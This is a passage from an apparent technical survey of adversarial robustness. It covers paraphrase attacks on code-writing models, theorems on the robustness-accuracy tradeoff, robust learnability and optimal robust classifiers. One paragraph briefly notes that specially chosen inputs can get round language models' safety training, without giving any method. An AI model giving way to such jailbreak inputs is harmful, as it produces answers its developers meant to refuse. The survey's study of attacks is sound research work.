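The researchers generated variants of a program description by replacing words with others that a statistical model of language places nearby. They tried the variants in order of distance until the code-writing model produced a program that behaved differently from the one it had written for the original description. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so they ran both on automatically generated tests.

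The experiment tested Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama2-13B and Falcon on 900 Java tasks. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The models were less robust on more complex tasks. Paul and colleagues conclude that a model typically fails after two or three words are replaced with close alternatives, and will probably still be right after a smaller change. But that conclusion depends on how they measured distance. When they ordered the variants by the number of word edits, the first one to fail had only 1.1 to 1.4 replaced words on average, so replacing a single word was often enough to cause a failure.

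Some of these failures may not be mistakes. For example, "protagonist" is listed as close to "character", and one sample variant asks for a program that replaces "a specified protagonist". Paul and his co-workers deliberately keep clumsy or ungrammatical wording, since real users make such errors. But a variant can also ask for something different, in which case a different program may be the right response. Their test compares the new program with the model's earlier one, as in the prediction-change definition, so it doesn't separate these cases from mistakes. The comparison is also harder to interpret when a language model chooses its words partly at random, because it may write two different programs for the same description.

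Inputs that defeat safety training fit these definitions even less well. Developers train language models to refuse certain harmful requests, but specially chosen inputs can get round this training. Such an input need not resemble any ordinary request or keep its meaning. It succeeds if the model answers when it should have refused, so testing for success means comparing the answer with a rule about acceptable answers, not with the model's answer to a nearby input.

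The AI standard ISO 24029, as Paul and colleagues quote it, defines robustness more broadly, as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Paul and colleagues divide this into adversarial robustness, when someone is trying to make the system fail, and operational robustness, when conditions vary naturally, as when a self-driving car meets rain or fog. No vision system could satisfy the ISO definition taken literally, because a covered lens removes the information the system needs. To test a system against the definition, testers must first list the circumstances and say whether these arise by chance or an attacker may choose among them.

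## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Training a classifier to ignore chosen changes to its inputs usually makes it less accurate on unaltered inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used Madry and colleagues' method to train networks at several L∞ radii. They attacked each robustly trained network at its own training radius. The table gives accuracies as percentages and includes the ordinary networks' accuracy under attack at the largest of these radii.

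| Dataset | Training radius | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 99.31 | 0.00 (at 0.3) |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.36 | 95.05 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.37 | 89.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 92.20 | 0.00 (at 8/255) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 89.64 | 69.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 86.54 | 57.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 79.57 | 41.93 |

On MNIST at radius 0.1, the robust classifier was no less accurate on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, the drop in ordinary accuracy grew with the radius and reached almost 13 percentage points. At radius 8/255, leaving half of each training batch unaltered raised ordinary accuracy to 84.72 per cent but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.56 per cent.

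Better training might remove this loss of accuracy, or the data might make it unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an example in which no training method can avoid it.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature of each input equals y with probability p, say 0.95. The other d features are only weakly correlated with y. Each is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

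Let d be 10,000 and η be 3/√d, or 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51 per cent of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87 per cent of the time.

An attacker who may change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move this average from 0.03y to −0.03y. A classifier that relies on the average is right only 0.13 per cent of the time under this attack. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95 per cent of the time, and no L∞ change smaller than 1 changes its predictions.

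Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then at any radius of 2η or more

robust accuracy ≤ pδ / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99 per cent accuracy can therefore have at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent accuracy can have at most 76 per cent. At 95 per cent accuracy the bound is also 95 per cent, which a classifier that uses only the first feature achieves. Any classifier with higher accuracy than this one must have lower robust accuracy.

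For the proof, consider an attacker who subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature, so that these features look exactly like those of an input with the opposite label. Let u be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose first feature matches the label, and v its error rate on the rest. The ordinary error is then

pu + (1 − p)v ≤ δ.

If the first feature matches y, the altered input looks like an unaltered one that has label −y and a misleading first feature. On such inputs the classifier answers −y except with probability v, so it gives the original label y with probability v. If the first feature doesn't match y, the same reasoning gives u. Robust accuracy is therefore at most

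pv + (1 − p)u.

Since p is at least one half, this is largest when u = 0 and all the errors fall on inputs with a misleading first feature. Then v is at most δ/(1 − p), which gives the bound.

The proof doesn't involve training data, so the bound also applies to a classifier trained on unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues show that ordinary training leads to the fragile solution. When the weak features are slightly stronger, a linear support vector machine reaches more than 99 per cent accuracy but less than 1 per cent robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the first feature alone.

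### The true label in this example

The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, because it compares the answer on the altered input with the original label y. But the altered input looks much more like an ordinary input with label −y. In log odds, the first feature typically counts 2.9 in favour of y, and the weak features count 18 against it. Someone who knew the distribution and saw only the altered input would usually give odds of about 3 million to one in favour of −y.

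Suppose the true label of any input is its most likely label. The attack then usually changes the true label. The most accurate classifier, which is right on 99.95 per cent of ordinary inputs, always gives the most likely label, so it makes no mistakes on altered inputs. It therefore has zero risk at every radius under the error-region definition of Diochnos and colleagues, and accuracy no longer conflicts with robustness.

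Tsipras and colleagues instead compare the classifier with people. A shift of 0.06 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1 is very hard to see, and they suggest that people may ignore features like this, which could be one reason machines outperform people on some benchmarks. If people judge by the first feature, the attack doesn't change their label, so robustness and accuracy do conflict.

Suggala and colleagues analyse both cases, using a reference classifier to decide which changes count as adversarial. If the reference is the most accurate possible classifier, then minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of adversarial risk still gives a classifier with the highest possible accuracy. If the reference is less accurate, as people would be in the example, reducing ordinary error and reducing adversarial risk can conflict, and the resulting classifier depends on the weight given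 to each.

The example therefore proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they do for photographs. That depends on whether photographs contain faint patterns that predict their labels but do not affect what people see.

### When the true function fails the test

Under the corrupted-instance definition, robustness and accuracy can conflict even when every input has a definite label. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals of length ε with alternating negative and positive labels. An attacker with radius ε can move any input into an interval with the other label. The table compares the true function with a classifier that always answers "positive". The error-region column isn't in their paper but follows from the definition.

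| Classifier | Ordinary error | Corrupted-instance risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The classifier that ignores its input is better than the other one under the corrupted-instance measure, and is in fact the best possible, but it is worse than the other under the error-region measure.

Suggala and colleagues show that, under the usual definition, this kind of conflict disappears if a classifier with the highest possible accuracy satisfies their margin condition, meaning it almost never has to change its answer within ε of an input. If no classifier with that accuracy satisfies the condition, putting enough weight on robustness reduces accuracy.

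They tested this on points spread evenly over two squares in the plane. One square runs horizontally from −3 to −1 and the other from 1 to 3. The squares have different majority labels, each carried by 70 per cent of the points in its square, so no classifier can have an error rate below 30 per cent. A vertical boundary at 0 achieves this rate and is at least 1 away from every point. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 points, and the error stayed at 30 per cent for every L∞ radius up to 1. At larger radii, the error rose when the weight on robustness was large.

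Even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict, a highly accurate classifier may be fragile. Suggala and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers. Suppose the first feature has mean 3y and standard deviation 1, and 10,000 other features are pure noise. The sign of the first feature matches the label 99.87 per cent of the time. A classifier with a weight of 3 on the first feature and 0.01 on each of the others is right 99.78 per cent of the time. But an attacker who changes each noise feature by 0.18 reduces its accuracy to about 0.2 per cent.

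Setting the 10,000 small weights to zero would make this classifier both more accurate and more robust. But in Tsipras and colleagues' example, the weak features carry real information, so removing them lowers accuracy. A successful attack on a network doesn't show which situation applies.

### Ordinary error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues split robust error into ordinary error and boundary error, the probability that h is right on x but changes its answer somewhere in the ball. The CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues classifies 93.68 per cent of ordinary images and 73.71 per cent of attacked images correctly, so its robust error of 26.3 per cent consists of 6.3 points of ordinary error and 20.0 points of boundary error.

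Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part. Let f(x) be a score whose sign is the classifier's answer, and let φ be a loss that falls as its argument rises, such as log₂(1 + e^(−a)) for an argument a. TRADES then minimises the average over the data of

φ( f(x) · y ) + maximum over x' in the ball of φ( f(x) · f(x') / λ ).

The first term is small when the score has the same sign as the label y. The second is small when the scores of x and x' have the same sign and neither is close to zero. If f(x) = 2 and λ = 1, the second term is 0.45 when the worst-case score is 0.5 and 1.89 when it is −0.5.

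The second term compares the classifier with itself, as in the prediction-change definition, so it could be computed on unlabelled images. By contrast, the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues has only one term, which uses the original label. The constant λ sets how much ordinary accuracy the defender will give up. In the alternating-intervals example, a very large λ leads to the true function, and a λ close to zero leads to the constant function.

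Zhang and colleagues derive the TRADES objective from an upper bound on robust error. They show that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every distribution, although one may hold for a particular distribution. TRADES reached a robust accuracy of about 57 per cent in a setting where the defences Athalye and colleagues examined had reached at most about 47 per cent. It also won a 2018 competition with around 2,000 entries.

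Both kinds of error are zero for a perfect classifier whose boundary stays more than ε from every input, so the split doesn't prove that reducing one must increase the other.

### A formula for two classes

Liu relates robust accuracy to ordinary accuracy, A, and stability, S, which is the probability that the classifier's answer stays the same when a given perturbation changes x to x'.

With two labels, there are two ways for the answer on x' to match the original label. Either the classifier was right on x and keeps its answer, or it was wrong on x and switches. If correctness and stability are independent, the first has probability AS and the second (1 − A)(1 − S), so

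robust accuracy = AS + (1 − A)(1 − S).

For A = 0.95 and S = 0.6, this gives 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59.

Liu's theorem assumes that every label is equally common, both in the data and among the classifier's answers. The proof also assumes independence, although the theorem doesn't list it as a condition. Real classifiers may well violate this assumption, because inputs near the decision boundary tend to be easier both to misclassify and to push across it. Without independence, an accuracy of 0.95 and a stability of 0.6 imply only that robust accuracy is between 0.55 and 0.65.

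Liu concludes that if S is below one half, raising accuracy lowers robust accuracy. This is correct for a fixed perturbation, which sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. But an attacker who wants a wrong answer can leave a misclassified input unchanged. In the worst-case setting, S becomes the probability that the answer is stable throughout the ball. The second term disappears, and robust accuracy is the product AS, or 0.57 in the example. For any fixed S above zero, robust accuracy rises with A, so the formula no longer implies that accuracy and robustness conflict.

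The theorem also covers any number of classes, K, but its formula is wrong in general when K is greater than two. For example, a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes and always changes its answer to another class chosen at random has A = 0.1 and S = 0. The formula gives it a robust accuracy of 90 per cent, but the correct figure is 10 per cent because most of the wrong answers change to other wrong answers.

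The error is in a step of the proof that gives each of the K − 1 wrong classes a weight of 1 − A, when they should share that weight between them. If mistakes and changes of answer are spread evenly over the classes, the corrected formula is

robust accuracy = AS + (1 − A)(1 − S) / (K − 1).

With ten classes, A = 0.95 and S = 0.6, this gives 0.572.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on real images. In the datasets they measured, images with different labels were more than twice the usual perturbation radius apart, except for a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

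They also prove that if inputs with different labels are always at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect accuracy and is robust at every input for any radius below r. This classifier gives each point the label of the nearest class, where the distance to a class is the distance to its closest member. An input of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change smaller than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the changed input is less than r from class y and more than r from the others, and its label stays the same.

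Building this classifier requires every possible member of each class, including images nobody has taken. With only the training images, the result is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can be wrong on new images. Yang and colleagues nevertheless expect that classifiers can achieve high accuracy and robustness on the test sets.

A large separation between sampled inputs is weak evidence against a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Data from the example of Tsipras and colleagues would also be widely separated, even though the theorem guarantees a conflict for that distribution. Any two inputs there are likely to differ greatly in at least one of the 10,000 noisy features. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest two with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, while twice the attack radius is only 0.12. Some function would therefore be accurate and robust on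 any such sample, but no one could find it without knowing the labels in advance.

The measurements rule out one simple explanation, that the images in these datasets are too close together for any classifier to label them all robustly. Human performance is better evidence that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label about 90 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, well above the accuracy of any network.

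### How much data robust training needs

Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the gap between what is possible in principle and what networks achieve. Networks trained with adversarial training or TRADES were much more accurate on training images than on test images, with and without an attack. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced this difference for TRADES and improved test accuracy both with and without an attack.

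A shortage of data would make a robust classifier less accurate than an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an ordinary one. According to Tsipras and colleagues, the number needed is larger by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of dimensions. In the setting Schmidt and colleagues studied, the conflict between robustness and accuracy disappears with unlimited data.

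A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each input has 10,000 features with standard deviation 1. Each feature has mean 0.2y or −0.2y, where y is the label, and the learner isn't given the sign. It multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average of the results as the weights of a linear classifier. The table gives approximate accuracies in per cent.

| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at L∞ radius 0.1 |
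|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 56 |
| 10 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

After training on one example, the classifier's weights are mostly noise. On a new input, the effects of this noise largely cancel, and the classifier is almost always right. But an attacker can choose the direction of each change to the input so that the effects of all the errors in the weights add up. More examples reduce the noise until the attack fails. Some classifier is almost perfect on this data both with and without an attack, so the early failures come entirely from having too few examples.

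Evidence from real datasets is mixed. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few images, robust training improved ordinary accuracy, especially on MNIST. As they added images, this gain shrank and then became a loss. They explain that learning to resist small changes helps a network when data are scarce, but with more data an ordinary network can learn weakly predictive patterns that a robust one must give up. This suggests that collecting more data won't necessarily close the accuracy gap, although even their largest training sets were small by later standards.

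Robust networks lose much less accuracy when they are trained on far more data. On CIFAR-10, the network of Madry and colleagues classifies 87.14 per cent of ordinary images correctly, 7.6 points less than an ordinary network on the same leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues' larger network, trained on 300 million synthetic images, is 1.1 points behind. The comparison is biased in favour of robust training, since an ordinary network might also benefit from extra data and computation. Even so, most of the earlier network's loss of accuracy was evidently not necessary for robustness at that radius.

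### Larger networks

A small network may be unable to represent a function that is both accurate and robust, even if one exists. Suggala and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using small radii so that their margin condition would hold approximately. With ordinary training, the combined ordinary and adversarial error fell as the networks grew. With adversarial training, ordinary error fell too. Their explanation for both results is that larger networks can get closer to the most accurate classifier, which is also robust under the margin condition. The argument assumes that training finds the best function a network can represent and that there are enough data to identify it.

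*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found the opposite pattern among 18 ImageNet networks, with the more accurate ones tending to be easier to attack. On its fitted curve, the L∞ change needed for an attack is about two-thirds smaller at 80 per cent accuracy than at 60 per cent. Tsipras and colleagues note that these networks had standard training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much accuracy they would lose through robust training. Because the networks also differ in design, the pattern is hard to attribute to accuracy itself. The two findings are compatible, because a larger network's better ordinary accuracy can lower its combined error even while its adversarial examples move closer to the original inputs.

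Larger networks and more data have continued to improve the results of robust training, as in the billion-parameter ImageNet network of Wang, Li and colleagues. But Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling curves for CIFAR-10 level off near 90 per cent, and they attribute the last ten points to attacked images that no longer fit their original labels. A network could score these points only by giving the old label to a picture that now shows something else, so gaining them with more data or a larger network would not be useful.

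## What can be learned under each definition?

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a defender has to find it from a limited number of examples. Learning theorists have found that whether this is possible depends heavily on the definition of robustness. The error-region definition compares h(x') with the true label of x', while the corrupted-instance definition compares it with the true label of x.

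### Learning with a guarantee

The standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The true function c belongs to a known class, such as the linear classifiers. A learner receives random labelled examples from an unknown distribution and returns a function h. The class is PAC learnable if some learner can get the error rate of h below any chosen level, with any chosen probability below 1, for every c in the class and every distribution. The number of examples may depend on the chosen error level and probability but not on the distribution. A proper learner must return a function from the class, while an improper one may return any function.

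Robust PAC learning replaces the error rate with adversarial risk at a fixed radius. The attacker acts only once h is in use, so the training examples are still unaltered. Gourdeau and colleagues study strings of n bits, where the radius is the number of bits an attacker may flip. They also require the number of examples to grow at most polynomially in n.

### Two targets that agree on the data

Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, under the error-region definition, almost no class is robustly learnable for every distribution, even if the attacker can flip only one bit.

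Suppose the true label is either the first bit of the string or the second, and the learner doesn't know which. In the data, the first two bits are always equal, so the two candidates agree on every example and the learner can't tell them apart, however many examples it sees. Without an attacker, it can return either one and make no errors. But if an attacker flips the first bit, the candidates disagree, and any function h the learner returns is wrong according to one of them. The adversarial risks of h against the two candidates therefore add up to at least 100 per cent, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more.

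The general proof finds a similar pair in nearly any class. If two functions agree on one string and disagree on another, we can change the first string into the second one bit at a time. At some step, a single flip turns a string z, where the functions agree, into one where they disagree. The proof then uses a distribution in which almost every input matches z on all the bits that either function uses. If there are 100 such bits and each differs from z with probability one in a billion, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a million examples will all match z on those bits. In that case a learner can't tell from the labels which function is the true one, but on nearly every test input, flipping one bit makes the two functions disagree.

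The only exceptions are classes that contain a single function, or two functions that disagree on every string, in which case one example identifies the true function. For any other class, more computing power doesn't help because the examples lack the necessary information.

### A threshold for simple rules

The distributions in this proof are contrived, so Gourdeau and colleagues also considered distributions in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a fixed factor. The simplest is the uniform distribution, where all strings are equally likely. They studied monotone conjunctions, which are rules that output 1 if every variable on a list is 1. Diochnos and colleagues had used the same rules to compare the definitions.

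A strong attacker still defeats every learner that sees a reasonable number of examples. Suppose the true rule is one of two conjunctions, each of 40 variables, with no variables in common. Each outputs 1 on about one string in a trillion, so a million random examples will almost certainly all have the label 0 and won't show which rule is true. If at least 20 of the first rule's variables are already 1, as they are in 56 per cent of strings, an attacker who can flip 20 bits can make that rule output 1 without affecting the second. The two rules then disagree on the altered string, so whatever function the learner returns is wrong there for one of them. Its adversarial risk is therefore at least 28 per cent against one of the two rules.

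Against a weaker attacker, Find-S is enough. This algorithm starts with every variable and deletes those that the examples rule out. For example, an attacker might be able to flip 10 bits of a 1,024-bit string, 10 being the base-2 logarithm of 1,024. If the true rule has 10 variables, about 24,000 examples are enough to find it exactly with 99 per cent probability, and the adversarial risk is then zero. If the true rule has 60 variables, Find-S may keep many useless ones. But the attacker can make the true rule output 1 on fewer than one string in ten million. Because the learned rule outputs 1 only where the true rule does, both output 0 on all the other strings, whichever bits the attacker flips.

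Gourdeau and colleagues show that these two arguments cover rules of every length when the attacker can flip on the order of log n bits. If the number of flips grows faster than log n, no learner succeeds with polynomially many examples. A polynomial number can still be huge. For uniform inputs and an adversarial risk of 10 per cent, the formula in their proof gives more than 10²² examples, although the algorithm may well need far fewer.

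*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* shows more precisely how the number of examples needed depends on the attacker. Robustly learning monotone conjunctions can take more than 2^(1.7ρ) examples when the attacker can flip ρ bits and ρ is at least 6. That is about 130,000 examples for 10 flips and 17 billion for 20. The bound also applies to any class that contains the monotone conjunctions, including the linear classifiers.

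The same paper extends the positive result to decision lists, which are sequences of if-then rules where the first rule that applies gives the answer. Each condition may involve at most k bits, for some fixed k. The learner runs an ordinary algorithm to much higher accuracy than usual. This works because if h and c differ on a small enough set of strings, the set of strings within log n flips of a difference is small too. The number of examples is again polynomial, but for k = 2 and uniform inputs the exponent is on the order of 16,000. It is an open question whether every class with an efficient ordinary learner can also be learned robustly against log n flips under the uniform distribution, though results for the classes studied so far suggest that it can.

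### Learners that may ask questions

A learner that can query the label of any n-bit string can find a monotone conjunction exactly with n queries. For each bit, it queries the string in which that bit is 0 and all the others are 1. The label is 0 if the conjunction includes that bit and 1 otherwise.

The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* considers a learner that may ask for the labels only of strings near its training examples. Under the uniform distribution, the number of examples needed to learn conjunctions still grows exponentially with the number of bits the adversary can flip. If a conjunction has many variables, a typical string has a 0 in about half of them, so every string close to it also has the label 0, and the learner learns nothing from the answers.

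Counterexamples help more. In a second model, the learner submits a function and a training input and finds out whether the function is correct everywhere in the ball around that input. If it isn't, the learner receives a point where it is wrong. When this ball has a smaller radius than the attacker's, many classes still have no learner that works for every distribution. When the radii are equal, the thesis gives learners that do. For linear classifiers on real-valued inputs, however, the number of queries has no upper limit unless the attacker's precision is limited. The model also assumes an oracle that can give the true label of every point in the ball.

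### Learning under the corrupted-instance definition

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) gives a more hopeful result for the corrupted-instance definition. The result depends on the VC dimension of a class, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways if the points aren't in a row, but they can't split any four points in all sixteen ways, so linear classifiers in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. Ordinary PAC learning with two labels is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

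Montasser and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning, whatever changes the attacker may make to each input. But for some classes and kinds of change, only an improper learner, which can choose a function outside the class, succeeds. Montasser's thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), points out that this rules out the common approach of choosing the function in the class with the lowest adversarial risk on the training data. Adversarial training approximates that approach.

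An example shows how a proper learner can fail. Suppose there are 300 inputs, all labeled "positive", and the balls around them don't overlap. Each function in the class answers "negative" at one point in each of 100 of these balls, which makes it vulnerable at those 100 inputs, and answers "positive" everywhere else. The class has one function for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two functions are negative at the same point, so the VC dimension of the class is only 1.

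Now suppose the data come from just 200 of the inputs, chosen so that some function in the class is robust at all of them. A proper learner that has seen 100 of these must still return a function that is vulnerable at 100 inputs. It can choose one that is robust at the inputs it has seen, but it can't tell which of the 200 inputs it hasn't seen belong to the data. Half of them do, so its function will be vulnerable at about 50 of the 200 inputs the data come from, which is an adversarial risk of 25 per cent. An improper learner can return the majority vote of three functions from the class. No two of them are negative at the same point, so the vote is positive everywhere and no attack on it succeeds.

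Montasser and colleagues' bound on the number of examples can be exponential in the VC dimension, and two papers from 2026 improve on it. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* obtains a linear bound from bagging, which trains a method on many random subsamples and combines the results, usually by a vote. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case, up to constant factors, whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make.

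The 2026 theorem compares robust and ordinary learning on the distributions that are hardest for each. On an easier distribution, like the one Schmidt and colleagues studied, an ordinary learner may need far fewer examples than in its worst case while a robust learner still needs many. The theorem is therefore consistent with their finding that robust classifiers can need far more data than ordinary ones.

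### Why the results do not contradict each other

In the corrupted-instance results, a learner only has to come close to the lowest adversarial risk of any function in the class. This standard is sometimes very easy to meet. Like parity functions, every function that copies one bit of a string has a corrupted-instance risk of 100 per cent if an attacker can flip that bit, so any learner can match it. Under the error-region definition, the true function has zero risk, so the learner has to get close to zero without knowing which function is true.

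A training example also provides less information under the error-region definition, because its label determines the required answer only at x, not throughout the ball around it. Montasser and colleagues' techniques therefore don't apply under this definition.

If the true label is constant in the ball around every input in the data, the two risks are equal and the positive results hold for both definitions. The distributions in Gourdeau and colleagues' impossibility proof violate this assumption, because flipping one bit of a typical input can change the true label under at least one candidate function. The assumption is roughly true for very small changes to photographs, so the impossibility theorem is little reason to give up on robust image classifiers.

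Robust learning can require too much computation under either definition. Gourdeau and colleagues start from any class of functions that is computationally hard to learn. They repeat each input bit 2k + 1 times and add the correct label as one extra bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from that bit. An attacker who can flip k bits can change the label bit but not the majority in any group of copies, so a robust learner has to solve the original hard problem. A modest number of examples contains enough information to solve it, but no efficient algorithm can do so.

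### Which points are in the ball?

The corrupted-instance definition still requires specifying exactly which points an attacker can reach. A classifier with labels 0 and 1 corresponds to the set A of inputs it labels 1. An input whose true label is 0 is vulnerable if the attacker can move it into A, so the vulnerable inputs form an expanded copy of A. Pydi and Jog compare three ways of expanding a set, using the interval (0, 1], which contains 1 but not 0.

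| An input is vulnerable if | Expanded set |
|---|---|
| some point of A is at most ε away (closed balls) | (−ε, 1 + ε] |
| some point of A is less than ε away (open balls) | (−ε, 1 + ε) |
| its distance to A is at most ε | [−ε, 1 + ε] |

The first and third rules differ at −ε. A contains points arbitrarily close to 0, so the distance from −ε to A is exactly ε, but every point of A is more than ε away from −ε. If ε is 0.1 and all the inputs with label 0 are at −0.1, the attacker succeeds on none of them under the first rule and on all of them under the third.

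The first rule describes the attacker correctly, but it can produce a set that has no probability. Probability theory usually assigns probabilities to Borel sets, which one can build from open sets in countably many steps. The expansion is a union of uncountably many balls, and Pydi and Jog show that it may not be a Borel set even when A is. The third rule always gives a closed set, which has a probability, but it lets the attacker move slightly farther than ε.

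The set from the first rule always lies between the sets from the other two. Pydi and Jog prove that, for inputs made of real numbers, those two sets differ only by a set of zero volume, so the set between them also has a well-defined volume. If the data have a probability density, all three rules give the same risk.

### Moving the whole distribution

Pydi and Jog also describe the attack as a change to the data distribution. The attacker may turn the distribution of each class into a new one, as long as no part of the probability moves further than ε. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest movement limit that lets an attacker turn one into the other. It depends on the longest move rather than the average, so if half of the inputs move by 0.2 and the rest stay put, the distance can be 0.2 even though the average move is 0.1. Under mild conditions, a classifier's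 adversarial risk equals its highest ordinary error rate on any class distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the originals.

This turns robust classification into a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses the shifted distributions. For inputs made of real numbers, Pydi and Jog prove that it doesn't matter who moves first and that the game has an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. An earlier paper found that no such equilibrium exists, but its game penalized the attacker for larger changes instead of setting a strict limit.

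The value of the game is the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve. To calculate it for two equally common labels, pair up as much of the probability of the two classes as possible, using only pairs of inputs at most 2ε apart. If D is the share left unpaired, then

lowest adversarial risk = (1 − D) / 2.

Suppose the inputs with label 0 are split evenly between 0 and 1, those with label 1 are split evenly between 0.15 and 3, and ε is 0.1. The inputs at 0 and 0.15 are close enough to pair, but those at 1 and 3 are not, so D is one half and the lowest risk is 25 per cent. The attacker can force this risk by moving the inputs at 0 and 0.15 to 0.075, where any classifier must get one of the two labels wrong.

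Researchers already knew this formula for equally common labels, and Pydi and Jog extended it to labels that are not equally common. Their results on the game cover only two labels. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) addresses more labels and other losses. All these formulas assume a known distribution. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same mathematics of moving probability to derive central limit theorems, which describe how much an estimate varies from one random sample to another.

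### The best possible robust classifier

Without an attacker, the most accurate classifier is the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its most likely label. An adversarial Bayes classifier has the lowest possible corrupted-instance risk. It is harder to find because the label it gives one point affects the risk at every input within ε of that point. Mathematicians have proved that at least one always exists for inputs made of real numbers.

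Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives a way to find all such classifiers for many distributions on a line. Let p₀ and p₁ be the densities of the two classes, weighted by how common each class is. If the classifier answers 0 to the left of a boundary a and 1 to the right, then where the densities are continuous the best boundary satisfies

p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε).

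Moving the boundary slightly to the right protects class 0 inputs near a − ε but exposes class 1 inputs near a + ε. At the best boundary, the two effects balance. With ε = 0, the formula gives the boundary of the Bayes classifier, where the two densities are equal.

Suppose two classes are equally common and have normal distributions centred at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 1. For every attack radius up to 1, the classifier with its boundary at 0 is both the most accurate and the most robust. The lowest possible risk rises from 16 per cent without an attacker to 31 per cent at radius 0.5 and 50 per cent at radius 1. Beyond radius 1, the best classifiers ignore the input and always predict the same class, and either class works equally well.

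Even at a small radius, equally robust classifiers can differ in accuracy. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 for a quarter of the inputs below 0 and three quarters of those above 0. At radius 0.2, every boundary from −0.2 to 0.2 gives the lowest possible adversarial risk, 40 per cent. But the ordinary error rate is 25 per cent with the boundary at 0 and 30 per cent with it at 0.2. Some of a robust classifier's loss of accuracy may therefore be avoidable, if the defender can choose the most accurate of the equally robust classifiers.

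Other differences between optimal classifiers have no effect on adversarial risk. If an attacker can already move every class 0 input in a small region out of it, and no class 1 input can reach it, the labels inside the region don't affect the risk. Frank treats two optimal classifiers as equivalent if every classifier that agrees with both wherever they agree is also optimal. The optimum is unique in Frank's sense if all optimal classifiers are equivalent. In the example with evenly spread inputs, the optimum isn't unique at any radius above zero.

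Adversarial training minimises a worst-case loss in the hope that this also minimises adversarial risk. Frank reports a follow-up result, published in 2025, for convex losses and data with a density. Minimising the worst-case loss is guaranteed to minimise adversarial risk exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique in this sense. When it isn't unique, adversarial training can minimise the loss and still leave the adversarial risk above its minimum, even with unlimited data.

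## Why do networks have adversarial examples, and are they unavoidable?

For some distributions of inputs, every classifier that makes even a few mistakes has adversarial examples close to most inputs. This follows from the geometry of high-dimensional space, so it holds whether or not the classifier is a network and however it was trained. Other explanations attribute adversarial examples to what networks learn, which makes it more plausible that better training could remove them.

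### How a small set of errors expands

Suppose each input x is a list of n independent numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the classifier h is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs. Under the error-region definition, the attacker has to move x into E, the set of inputs that h misclassifies. An attack at radius ε therefore succeeds on every input within ε of E. The defender wants E to have the shape that grows least when expanded by ε.

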